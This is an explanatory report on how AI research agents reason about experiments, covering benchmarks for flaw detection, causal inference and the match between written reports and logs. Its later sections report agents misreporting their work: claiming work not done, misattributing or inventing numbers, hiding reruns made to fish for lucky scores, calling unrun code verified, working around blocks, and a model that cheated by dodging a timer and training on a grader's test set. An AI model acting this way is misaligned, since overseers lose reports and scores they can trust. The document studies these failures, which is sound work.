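The benchmark leaves out pairs that some models had found easy, so the rest are harder than average. Ebadian and colleagues still regard the scores as optimistic for real research, where a proposal can have several interacting weaknesses instead of one planted flaw. Some of the answers are also debatable. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark is valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but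 not that it made the experiment clearly worse.

Doubts about validity are greatest for pairs that all the models get wrong. Of the reviewed pairs that all three of the strongest early models got wrong, reviewers judged only 66% valid. In a smaller trial, four models made three attempts at each of 28 pairs. They did well on most, but on one confounded comparison from a graph learning paper they chose correctly in only 2 of 12 attempts. The models may share a blind spot, which would be worrying, or the question may be flawed.

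### Noticing the flaw in one's own experiment

An agent at work has a harder job than a model taking this test. The two designs in a pair are nearly identical, so comparing them reveals the twenty or so words that matter, but an agent has only one design and no clean copy to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues imitated this by having models rate each design alone, from 0 to 100, and counting a success when the original got the higher rating. Every model scored 4 to 19 points lower than it had with pairs. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%, but guessing would now score 50%.

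Hints helped a lot on a harder subset of pairs. Accuracy rose when the researchers told the model that one design contained a flaw, and rose further when they named the type of flaw. People can't give an agent such hints about a mistake they haven't noticed, but they can ask it to look for flaws. In another small trial, models saw only the tampered version of 59 designs and had to list each design's flaws by severity. They placed the planted flaw among the more serious ones 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Those designs may have been easier, and a long list of flaws will include the right one fairly often. Even so, asking a model what is wrong with a design seems to work much better than asking it for a grade.

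The agent also wrote the design, so the justification for each choice is already in its context, and models tend to accept plausible justifications. Ebadian and colleagues did not test whether models introduce such flaws into their own designs, or whether they judge their own work as well as they judge other people's. Some confounders are not in the design. The plan behind the twenty-run log could have been sound and would not have included the imbalance between long and short runs, which built up one decision at a time.

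Unlike a judge of written proposals, an agent can run another experiment. It can drop a suspicious feature and see how far the score falls, or shuffle the training labels and check that the score on the real test labels drops to chance. It can also train the baseline for as long as the new method, much as the Personas agent did with its rival method.

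## Claims about what caused a result

A claim about how the new loss term raised the honesty score needs separate evidence, even after a clean comparison has shown that it did.

Suppose the agent has increased the term's weight and trained ten new pairs of models. The two models in each pair share a seed and differ only in whether the term was used in training. The average honesty score is 61 without the term and 67 with it, a difference much larger than the noise. The agent has also found a *feature*, a pattern of activity inside the network, that is strong when the model goes along with a user's opinion. This deference feature is weaker in the models trained with the term. The agent writes that the term makes the model more honest "by suppressing the deference feature".

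### Three claims from one log

That sentence combines three claims, and the agent has evidence for only two of them:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a weaker deference feature score higher on honesty | Measurements of both in many models | Yes |
| Adding the term raises the score | Training with and without the term, all else equal | Yes |
| The term raises the score by weakening the feature | Changing the feature directly and measuring honesty | No |

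The term could weaken the feature and separately raise the score, and training more pairs of models would not rule that out.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lays out in a table. Seeing and doing correspond to the first two rows above. Imagining covers counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. A claim about a mechanism answers a counterfactual question, namely what the score would have been if the feature had changed and the training had not. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions.

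The part of the gain that passes through the feature has an exact definition. Let Y(a, b) be the average score of models trained with setting a (1 with the term, 0 without) when the feature is held at the strength it has under setting b. The total gain is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), or 6 points. The part that passes through the feature is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), and the rest is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1). Statisticians call the two parts the natural indirect effect and the natural direct effect. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) places both on the top level of Pearl's causal hierarchy.

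In medicine nobody can observe Y(0, 1) directly, because it would require a patient who skips the drug but has the body chemistry of someone who took it. With neural networks, the agent can create this combination by taking a model trained without the term and, on each prompt, overwriting the feature with its value in the paired model. This assumes that the feature means the same thing in both networks, which is plausible if both started from the same weights but worth checking.

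### An ablation with a rival explanation

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or alters one part of a system to see what that part contributes. It is most useful when two explanations predict different results.

In this example the obvious rival is answer length. Suppose the term also shortened the average answer from 120 words to 70. A short answer has less room to contradict an earlier one, so the score could rise with no change in the model's willingness to defer. The feature might then be weaker only because it tends to appear late in long, hedging answers. The two explanations predict these scores:

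| Condition | If the feature explains the gain | If length explains the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Without the term, unaltered | 61 | 61 |
| With the term, unaltered | 67 | 67 |
| Without the term, feature weakened, answers kept long | 67 | 61 |
| Without the term, feature unchanged, answers kept short | 61 | 67 |
| With the term, feature restored, answers kept short | 61 | 67 |
| With the term, feature still weak, answers kept long | 67 | 61 |

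The agent's report rests on the first two rows, where the explanations agree.

The agent can control length by asking for answers of about 70 or 120 words. This request might itself affect honesty, so the agent also has to give the matching request to the unaltered models. It should also weaken an unrelated feature by the same amount. If that raises the score too, the gain comes from disturbing the network, not from weakening deference.

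Real results will probably be messier than the table. If weakening the feature in the models trained without the term raises the score to 63, the feature accounts for two of the six points. If restoring it in the models trained with the term then removes five points, the feature matters more once the term has changed something else, and no single percentage describes its share. The feature could also lower the score by making answers longer. In that case, weakening it would raise the score when answer length can vary, but not when the agent fixes the length.

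None of this requires new training, because the agent tests the same twenty models under each condition. Comparing each model with itself also cancels much of the seed noise.

Language models are only moderately good at planning ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) gave models the method sections of machine learning papers and compared the ablations they proposed with those in the full papers. Ten doctoral students, each working on one paper, scored an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The models were better at proposing to remove a component than to replace it with something sensible, and they often suggested changing a hyperparameter (a setting such as the learning rate) instead. The honesty example needs replacements, because the agent has to set the feature and the length to chosen values. The students picked their own papers from a list of fifteen, which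 may have helped them, and the benchmark gives no credit for a good ablation that the original researchers didn't run.

### CausalPitfalls

The best-known mistakes in causal reasoning have their own benchmark, CausalPitfalls, which Du, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, built from simulated data with known causal effects. It has 75 questions and 75 datasets in six categories:

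- confounding and selection bias
- interventions, including how experiments differ from observation
- counterfactual outcomes
- mediation, meaning effects that pass through an intermediate variable
- causal discovery, such as working out which of two variables affects the other
- generalization to other populations, times and settings

The mediation category includes mediators that share a hidden cause with the outcome, a problem similar to the one with the deference feature. The 75 questions are 15 core questions, each written at five levels of difficulty. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

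Du and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. In one condition the models read the raw data and answered directly. In the other they wrote analysis code and interpreted its output. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers against a rubric. The table shows the five strongest models, with scores as percentages of the available points:

| Model | Average, no code | Average, code | Confounding, no code | Confounding, code | Mediation, no code | Mediation, code |
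|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 17.3 | 47.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 25.9 | 38.6 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 20.1 | 37.2 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 32.9 | 40.5 | 41.7 |

Code helped a lot with confounding, where the right calculation is often a simple comparison within groups. It lowered the scores of four of these five models on mediation, which was one of the two categories where the models' code failed most often. Some of the small models did worse overall with code, largely because their code failed.

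Scores fell sharply without hints. With code, o4-mini's score dropped from 57% on the easiest versions to 33% on the hardest, which are closer to a research agent's normal work.

These figures are rubric scores, so 43% doesn't mean that 43% of the conclusions were correct. Three doctoral students in statistics regraded 150 answers, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum. That is close enough to trust the large gaps in the table, but the 2.3-point gain in o4-mini's average could easily be noise.

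In a separate demonstration, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink and its effect on health, changing only the brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was good for people and "UltraSugar" was bad for them, whatever the data showed. An agent that has named a variable `honesty_loss` may be similarly prone to drawing conclusions from the name instead of the data.

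### Current models

Newer benchmarks suggest that models have become much better at answering well-posed causal questions but are still unreliable when they have to investigate such questions themselves.

*CausalDS* gives an agent a table of noisy data and a story that implies a causal structure. Every model that Leban and colleagues tested could recover the structure from the story. On the harder of two exams, GPT-6 Astra got 90% of the right-or-wrong questions correct and Claude Fable 5.1 got 85%, while the weakest model got 47%. The most common reasoning error was to claim that a question could be answered from the data when it could not. Even models that correctly answered nearly every answerable question declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones. If the agent is asked whether the deference feature explains the gain and has only its log to go on, it should decline to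 answer.

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, tested whether agents can find a cause by experiment. The agent takes charge of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. It has about 25 controls and 15 experiments, and must recommend a fix and explain the cause. The variable names are realistic, but the benchmark assigns their causal roles at random, so background knowledge doesn't help. Each agent attempted 54 cases:

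| Agent | Tested a relevant control on its own | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 17% |

Across the twelve models tested, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation. The test is strict because the agent has to identify the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlates and the direction of each control's effect. When two independent causes had each contributed to the drop, no model fixed more than 6% of cases. An honesty gain that comes partly from the feature and partly from shorter answers also has two independent causes.

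Some of these failures come from the scaffold, which shows the agent only its latest result and its own notes. With access to the full history, Astra got both the fix and the explanation right in 56% of cases, up from 41%. The results are also noisy, as Sol's rate on the same cases was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between results and understanding in *CausalGame*, where agents designed drones to survive missions with hidden dangers. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning, and few of the sessions with good survival rates did. The 30 models were slightly older, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the AI judges agreed only moderately on the causal scores. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), agents often predicted motion under an altered law of drag while naming the wrong mechanism. When gravity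 was altered instead, they often named the right mechanism but failed to predict the motion.

### Correct answer, wrong mechanism

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, argues from such failures that research agents are reliable tools but unreliable co-authors. The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists apply a finding beyond the conditions in which they tested it.
2. The explanation of the finding determines where they expect it to hold.
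3. Checking the result under the original conditions can't expose a wrong explanation.
4. Agents sometimes reach correct results with wrong explanations, and don't reliably test those explanations themselves.

Eulig concludes that evaluators should separately score the result, the explanation, and whether the agent revises its beliefs when the evidence goes against them.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. As evidence for the fourth, Eulig ran 28 trials in which an agent had to find a way to tell muons from electrons. The agent could simulate a light detector buried in ice and record when each photon arrived. Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 of the trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did four each. Eulig found that the agent got a correct result but explained it with the wrong mechanism in four of the Claude trials and three of the Gemini trials.

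In three of the Claude cases, agents given no hint about what to measure made the same mistake. They computed the share of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration. At 10 metres this was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents attributed the difference to a sharper initial burst of light from electrons. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the total duration, so most of the others fell into the first quarter. In the first nanosecond, the share was higher for muons (0.37) than for electrons (0.17). The agents never calculated this, although they had the data.

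The fourth Claude agent received a false hint that electrons give more early light, and correctly rejected it based on the evidence. It then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and claimed that geometry gives muons a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It did not check this claim against its own table, which showed a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.5 for electrons.

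The paper's subtitle refers to agents that "defend general claims their own data contradicts", which fits four of the seven cases well. The three agents that misread the early light had limited their claims to short distances, and the contradiction between those claims and their data appeared only after a calculation they hadn't done. In one of the Gemini cases, the agent's run at 25 metres reversed the order it had predicted, but the reversal was noise, and the predicted order returned when Eulig pooled all the runs.

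Eulig proposes a *regime-shift check* for such claims. A reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict what should happen under a condition that the agent didn't use to support it, then checks the data for that condition. For example, if deference explains the honesty gain, the gain should be small on prompts where the user expresses no opinion. The check flagged four of the seven cases. The other three required a second test that works only if the reviewer already knows the right measure. Eulig designed both tests after identifying the cases, so catching all seven doesn't show how well the tests would work on new ones. A wrong explanation can also pass if its prediction happens to be correct.

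The check also needs enough data. At 25 metres, muons have the wider spread, but 5 of 26 individual runs showed the opposite. A reviewer who relied on one run would reject a true prediction about 19% of the time.

These trials show that the error happens, which is all Eulig claims, but they can't show how often. Three of the five Claude agents without hints made the error, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. One person judged every case, and the counts depend on those judgements. An earlier abstract of *Position* reported four Gemini cases instead of three. A five-step checklist eliminated the error in five Claude trials, but both Gemini agents that used it still made the error. All three models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

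Evidence from other fields makes it less likely that the problem is limited to particle physics. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined 619 scientific reasoning tasks step by step. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, agents made unsupported claims in 53% of the tasks and used contradictory evidence to change their output in only 26%. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that inflated contributions were one of the two most common faults in 300 machine learning and optimization runs.

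### The comparison with human researchers

People overstate mechanisms too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which papers about the internals of neural networks report correlations in the language of interventions or counterfactuals. The agent's sentence about the deference feature fits this pattern. Du and colleagues reanalysed a 2015 study in a leading journal that linked gender to success in winning Dutch research grants, and found no statistical evidence of bias within any discipline. They also overstate their own results, describing "substantial gains across every task" from code in the caption of their overview figure, although mediation scores fell for most of the strong models.

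The reply is a good answer to anyone who says that agents are worse than people at this, because Eulig's trials had no human participants. But the agent's claim about the feature still lacks evidence, as it would if a person had made it.

Comparing agents' drafts with published papers would be unfair to the agents, because colleagues, reviewers and editors have removed some of the errors from the papers. A fair test would give researchers and agents the same question, the same simulator or training code, and the same computing budget, and collect first drafts from both. Graders who don't know who wrote each draft would record the level each causal claim asserts and the level its evidence supports. They would then show each author a result that contradicts the claim and record whether the author revises it.

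The test would have to be much larger than anything described here, because distinguishing an error rate of 20% from one of 40% with 80% power takes about 80 drafts from each group. The graders should also record which mistakes people make, because three of Eulig's five unguided agents made the same one. If human errors are more varied, a second researcher is more likely to catch the first researcher's mistake than a second copy of the agent is to catch the first copy's, even if both groups make errors equally often.

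## Written reports that do not match the experiment logs

An agent can run a sound experiment, read the scores correctly and still describe them wrongly in the write-up, which is the only part most people will read. In the ten runs from the first section, honesty averaged 61 without the new loss term and 63 with it. A report on those runs could go wrong in four ways:

| Fault | What the agent writes | What the log contains |
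|---|---|---|
| Invented number | "Honesty also rose from 70 to 74 on a second benchmark." | No run on a second benchmark |
| Real number, wrong condition | "With the term, the average score is 66." | An average of 63, and a score of 66 for seed 2 alone |
| Selective reporting | "With seed 2, the term raised honesty from 58 to 66." | Both of those scores, and eight other runs |
| Conclusion stronger than the numbers | "The average rose from 61 to 63, so the term makes models more honest." | Both averages, with a 95% interval for the gain from −1.5 to +5.5 |

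Searching the log for each number catches only the invented result. The 66 is in the log, so a reader has to check what it measures. The sentence about seed 2 is true but misleading, only because the agent left out the other eight runs. The averages in the last row are correct, but a reader has to calculate the interval to see that the claim is too strong.

### Nine agents and 135 papers

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, on subjects from quantum computing to materials science. Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished research directions and listed what a good follow-up would need. The agents had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the scaffold could restart it to check and improve its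 work, for up to five rounds.

GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times against a list of criteria, with access to the agent's code and logs. Some of the criteria concerned integrity, for example that the numbers in the paper trace to the logs. The agents could read all the requirements before they started. A criterion counted as met if at least three of the four gradings agreed, and a paper failed the integrity check if it missed a single one. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. Many had several defects:

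| Defect | Papers out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The agent claimed work it had not done | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analysed these judgments in *Beyond fabrication* and found that failing reports typically describe work close to what the agent did, but not the same. One agent reported 400 training epochs when its logs show 320, and another claimed ten seeds when it had run nine. Across all the papers, 469 of 2,376 integrity criteria (about 20%) failed. Each paper had around 18 criteria and failed if it missed any of them, so a 20% failure rate per criterion became 84% per paper.

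GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. If a paper needs to meet only 90% of the criteria, the first three agents pass on 13, 9 and 9 papers, and the other six still never pass. The published breakdown of defects accounts for at most two of Astra's four failures. Passing is also weak evidence of good research, since only one of the 135 papers contained everything the instructions required and none met the standard that the scientists had set.

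Astra graded its own papers as well as the others. To check whether this affected the results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Opus 5.5 also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism probably doesn't explain Astra's lead. But Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, while Astra passed 6, so the figure of 114 depends a good deal on which model does the grading.

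Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' work records by hand to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete or correct. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four methods at two problem sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. The model then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. An agent can falsely claim to have completed its work in this way without intending to mislead.

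In 34 of the records, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and either documented the shortfall or went ahead with a poorer solution. This is weak research, but where the agent documented the shortfall, it reported honestly.

### Tracing numbers to their source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know whether agents had invented the unsupported numbers or mixed them up. They took 18 of the papers and labelled 256 numbers by hand. For each one, the labeller saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could open other files as well. Of the 256, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 divide as follows:

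| Label | Numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the agent described | 158 | 75% |
| In the files, but for a different experiment, metric or run | 47 | 22% |
| Not in the files | 6 | 3% |

The sample included extra numbers that a program had already matched to a source. After correction for this, roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers lack the right source, though about 81% of those do appear somewhere in the files.

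The labels are fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45. When the main labeller redid 20 labels without seeing the originals, five changed, all to "wrong source", so the count of 47 may be slightly low.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers in papers written by agents are misattributed. In one typical case, an agent credited its own method with the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992. Some agents reported a single seed's error as the average over three seeds.

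Alfaqeeh and colleagues' 81% figure is weaker evidence of mix-ups than it looks, because the files hold so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. When the researchers shifted reported numbers slightly, producing values that were certainly wrong, 88% of the shifted values still matched an entry. An invented number would therefore usually have landed in the "wrong source" group too. One agent reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, and the match in its files was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The researchers describe such unrelated matches as few but don't count them. Cases like the baseline's fidelity are better evidence of mix-ups.

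Some of the six numbers with no match in the logs came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so the lack of a match does not prove that the agent made them up.

In 68 of the 135 papers, agents claimed work they had not done. They invented numbers less often. An agent that runs nine seeds but reports ten has claimed work it did not do, even if every score in its table is real.

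Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that traces numbers without using a language model. It finds entries in the result files that round to the reported number, then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each entry. The score for a match is

shared words / √(distinct words in either × words around the number).

The program certifies a number if the number's best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of ten nearby decoy values. In the labelled sample, it certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. It certifies about a quarter of the numbers in a typical paper, but most of the others are traceable too, so an uncertified number isn't necessarily false.

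The program would not catch the misattributed average in the honesty report. Suppose the agent writes that "the average honesty score with the term is 66.0", but 66.0 is the result of a single run, which the log labels "honesty, term, seed, 2". The sentence has four content words (average, honesty, score, term), two of which also appear in the label, and the sentence and label together have six distinct words. The score is therefore 2/√(6 × 4), or 0.41, well above the threshold. The decoys run from 65.0 to 67.0 in steps of 0.2, and none of them is in the log, so the program would certify the number.

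A language model given the same evidence as the human labellers recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their program on 99 of the papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. They attribute this gap to differences in how traceable the agents' numbers are. In the labelled sample, the program certified 50% of Sol's traceable numbers and 49% of the other agents', which they take as evidence that it works equally well on every agent's files.

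But about 40% of the labelled numbers were drawn from the certified ones, which pushes that share towards half whichever agent wrote the paper. Some agents may simply label their result files more clearly. This could also explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the judge even though the program certified only 14% of its numbers.

A script that copies numbers from the result files into the paper would prevent many mix-ups, and so would a rule that every number must link to the run that produced it. Neither would stop an agent from leaving runs out.

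### A better score from repeated runs

The research group Epoch AI found selective reporting by agents in InnovationEval, a test of whether they can invent a machine learning method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a new technique for the later stages of training a language model, and had to beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

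Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. This figure compares scores after similar amounts of time, because Sol's method made training much slower, and counts only the part of the method that was within the rules. A more generous assessment gives 35%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Two agents, Fable 5 and Sol, repeated nearly identical training runs in the hope of getting lucky scores. The transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

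The agents also overstated what they had invented. They described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods they had built on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A reader could have checked every number against its run, found them all correct, and still wrongly concluded that the agents had invented a useful new method.

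Newer models also wrote reports that did not match their logs, but in a different way. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the SDPO paper in its training data, and got the highest score by reimplementing part of the technique. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but did not mention SDPO when describing its method. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score.

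Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting of this kind in their shadow evaluations. Their agents had an open question to answer, whereas the agents in InnovationEval had a score to beat, which may have encouraged them to search for lucky results. Both studies are too small to establish that the type of task explains the difference, and they used different models.

Selective reporting seems rare in *Into the Unknown*, where the judge found it in 5% of the criteria that covered it. But a judge can detect selective reporting only if the agent kept a record of the runs it left out of its report.

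### 886 working sessions

Writing a whole paper unsupervised is still an unusual job for a language model. Anthropic looked at ordinary use in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), which are two releases of one model. The company took 886 everyday sessions with a nearly final version. Claude screened the transcripts using two prompts, one for clear problems that seemed fixable and the other for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. The card groups similar issues together and gives the size of five groups:

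| Failure | Cases in 886 sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

The first, second and last groups consist of reporting faults. They total 60 cases, or 7% of the sessions if no session is in more than one group.

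In a session from the largest group, a user launched a software change and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude reported that the release was healthy, with "no error signal at all", but it had searched for only one kind of error and missed 77,000 of another kind that had accumulated under different names. In the review that followed, Claude listed an unrelated alert among the effects of the release, although the alert had gone off at 21:34, about three and a half minutes before the change took effect. A helper agent had noted that the alert came four minutes before the launch, and Claude repeated the timing without seeing that the release could not have caused the alert. Claude corrected the mistake only after the user asked whether it was sure.

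Claude attached the correct time of a real alert to the wrong event, which is the same fault as putting a real score in the wrong row.

Two other cases are closer to invention and overstatement. In the first, Claude reported a security flaw in which one customer's requests might use another's credentials, but the session it had created to test this contained no activity. In the second, it told a user that a rebuilt workflow was "verified end-to-end" after checking the code without running it. The workflow failed immediately when the user ran it.

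The screening probably missed milder cases. The card also describes four sessions as typical of how staff use the model, and two of them contain reporting faults. In one, Claude presented a code change as "verified by tonight's run" although the code had changed since that run. In the other, it confidently made a false claim about how some software runs. Four sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but two out of four would be surprising if only 7% of sessions contained such a fault.

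The 7% rate for sessions can't be compared with the 84% of papers that failed in *Into the Unknown*. Users could object during a session, and a fault counted only if the screening model flagged it. The follow-up papers summarized hours of unsupervised work, and a judge checked each one against the files, criterion by criterion. Longer projects also have more chances for error. If 7% of sessions contain a fault and faults occur independently, a project as long as 30 sessions has an 89% chance of containing at least one. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked with their program had an average of 147 numbers each. Even if only 2% of those numbers were wrong, about 95% of papers would contain an error. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that agents are more careless in long projects.

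Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a test of whether the model reports flawed data, but does not repeat the session count. The model had to analyse a dataset that contained a planted flaw, such as missing values, or that the existing code handled badly. Opus 5 pointed out the problem every time. Mythos 5, the model behind the 60 cases above, did equally well, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how a model reports its own work. In *Into the Unknown*, Opus 5 claimed work it had not done in 11 of its 15 papers. The card also mentions a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

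Newer models make fewer false claims of completed work. On the same 15 tasks, Claude Opus 5 made such claims in 11 papers, Opus 5.5 in 2, and GPT-6 Astra in 1. The drop between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is statistically significant (p = 0.003), and Anthropic published the two models' system cards two months apart. Opus 5.5 still failed the integrity check on 11 papers, and Anthropic wrote in its system card (September 2026) that the model is "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

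## What the benchmarks measure and what they miss

Benchmarks for research agents score five different things, and a high score means something different in each case:

| What the test scores | What a high score implies about reading a real experiment log |
|---|---|
| Answers to statistics questions | The model knows the right method when somebody asks for it. |
| Detection of planted flaws | The model can recognise a flaw in a short text that contains one. |
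| The final metric of an engineering task | The agent found something that works, by whatever route. |
| The conclusion drawn from an experiment | The agent's answer matches the answer key. |
| The whole research process | The agent handled its evidence soundly, as far as the grader could tell. |

### Knowing statistics and noticing flaws

Current models know textbook statistics well. *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 22,262 problems from textbooks, exams and courses, and 84,179 proof tasks from statistics journals. On a sample of 1,000 textbook problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.4 88% and Claude Opus 4.7 87%. On 900 proof tasks from recent papers, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 62%. The general level is clear, although the results table contains at least one mistake, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall textbook score of 90.7 is higher than both its graduate and undergraduate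 averages (89.7 and 82.9). In *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o scored highest, with 65% on 11,623 questions, many of them about which hypothesis test suits the data.

An agent comparing scores of 63 and 61 has to recognize on its own that the comparison raises a statistical question, which an exam question would make obvious. In Liu's forecasting test, the commercial models applied a strict standard of evidence only when instructed to.

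*StatABench* (2026) also has models write open-ended analysis reports, which a language model grades. This task is closer to a research agent's work, but a report doesn't show the analyses the model left out.

Tests with planted flaws require more judgement because they don't specify which method to use. But the main test in *Tampered ML* lets the model compare a flawed design with a sound one, which an agent reading its own log can't do. CausalPitfalls does supply data, but the data is simulated, and the questions specify which effect to look for.

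### The final metric

Many benchmarks for machine learning agents score them on a single number, such as accuracy on held-out data. MLE-bench, for example, uses 75 competitions from the data science site Kaggle and awards agents medals according to where they would have placed. Ding and colleagues argue that a win on such a leaderboard "certifies output but not method". An agent that reaches a high score through an unprincipled search gets the same credit as one that reasoned correctly.

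The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model set new highs on Anthropic's open-ended engineering tasks but cheated in some trials. In one task, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the evaluation timed. In another, it found the grader's test set and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those trials. In a survey of 18 people, the model's main weaknesses compared with an entry-level researcher included "verification" and "epistemics", which the engineering scores had not revealed.

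### Choosing experiments efficiently

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in the agents' favour. Its eight research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, are kept private so that no model could have seen them. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a fixed second model writes all the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task is the baseline.

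The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model needed to reach it. If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The comparison is strict because it sets the model's average over six runs per task against the best of about three experts. The interval is wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and Opus 5.5 attempted only seven of the eight tasks and refused the other.

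This result is only a partial test of valid inference. A model that misread most of its results would waste its time, so Opus 5.5 must be reading many of them correctly. But the score depends on the final submission, and an agent needs less evidence to choose a submission than to support a claim.

Suppose a new training recipe is truly 0.4 points better than the old one, and scores from single runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. An agent that runs each recipe once and keeps the higher scorer will choose correctly 64% of the time. Running a second seed for each doubles the compute and raises this to only 69%. If the goal is the best score by the deadline, it may be right to use that compute on a new idea instead. But if the agent then reports that the new recipe is better, it has hardly any evidence for that claim.

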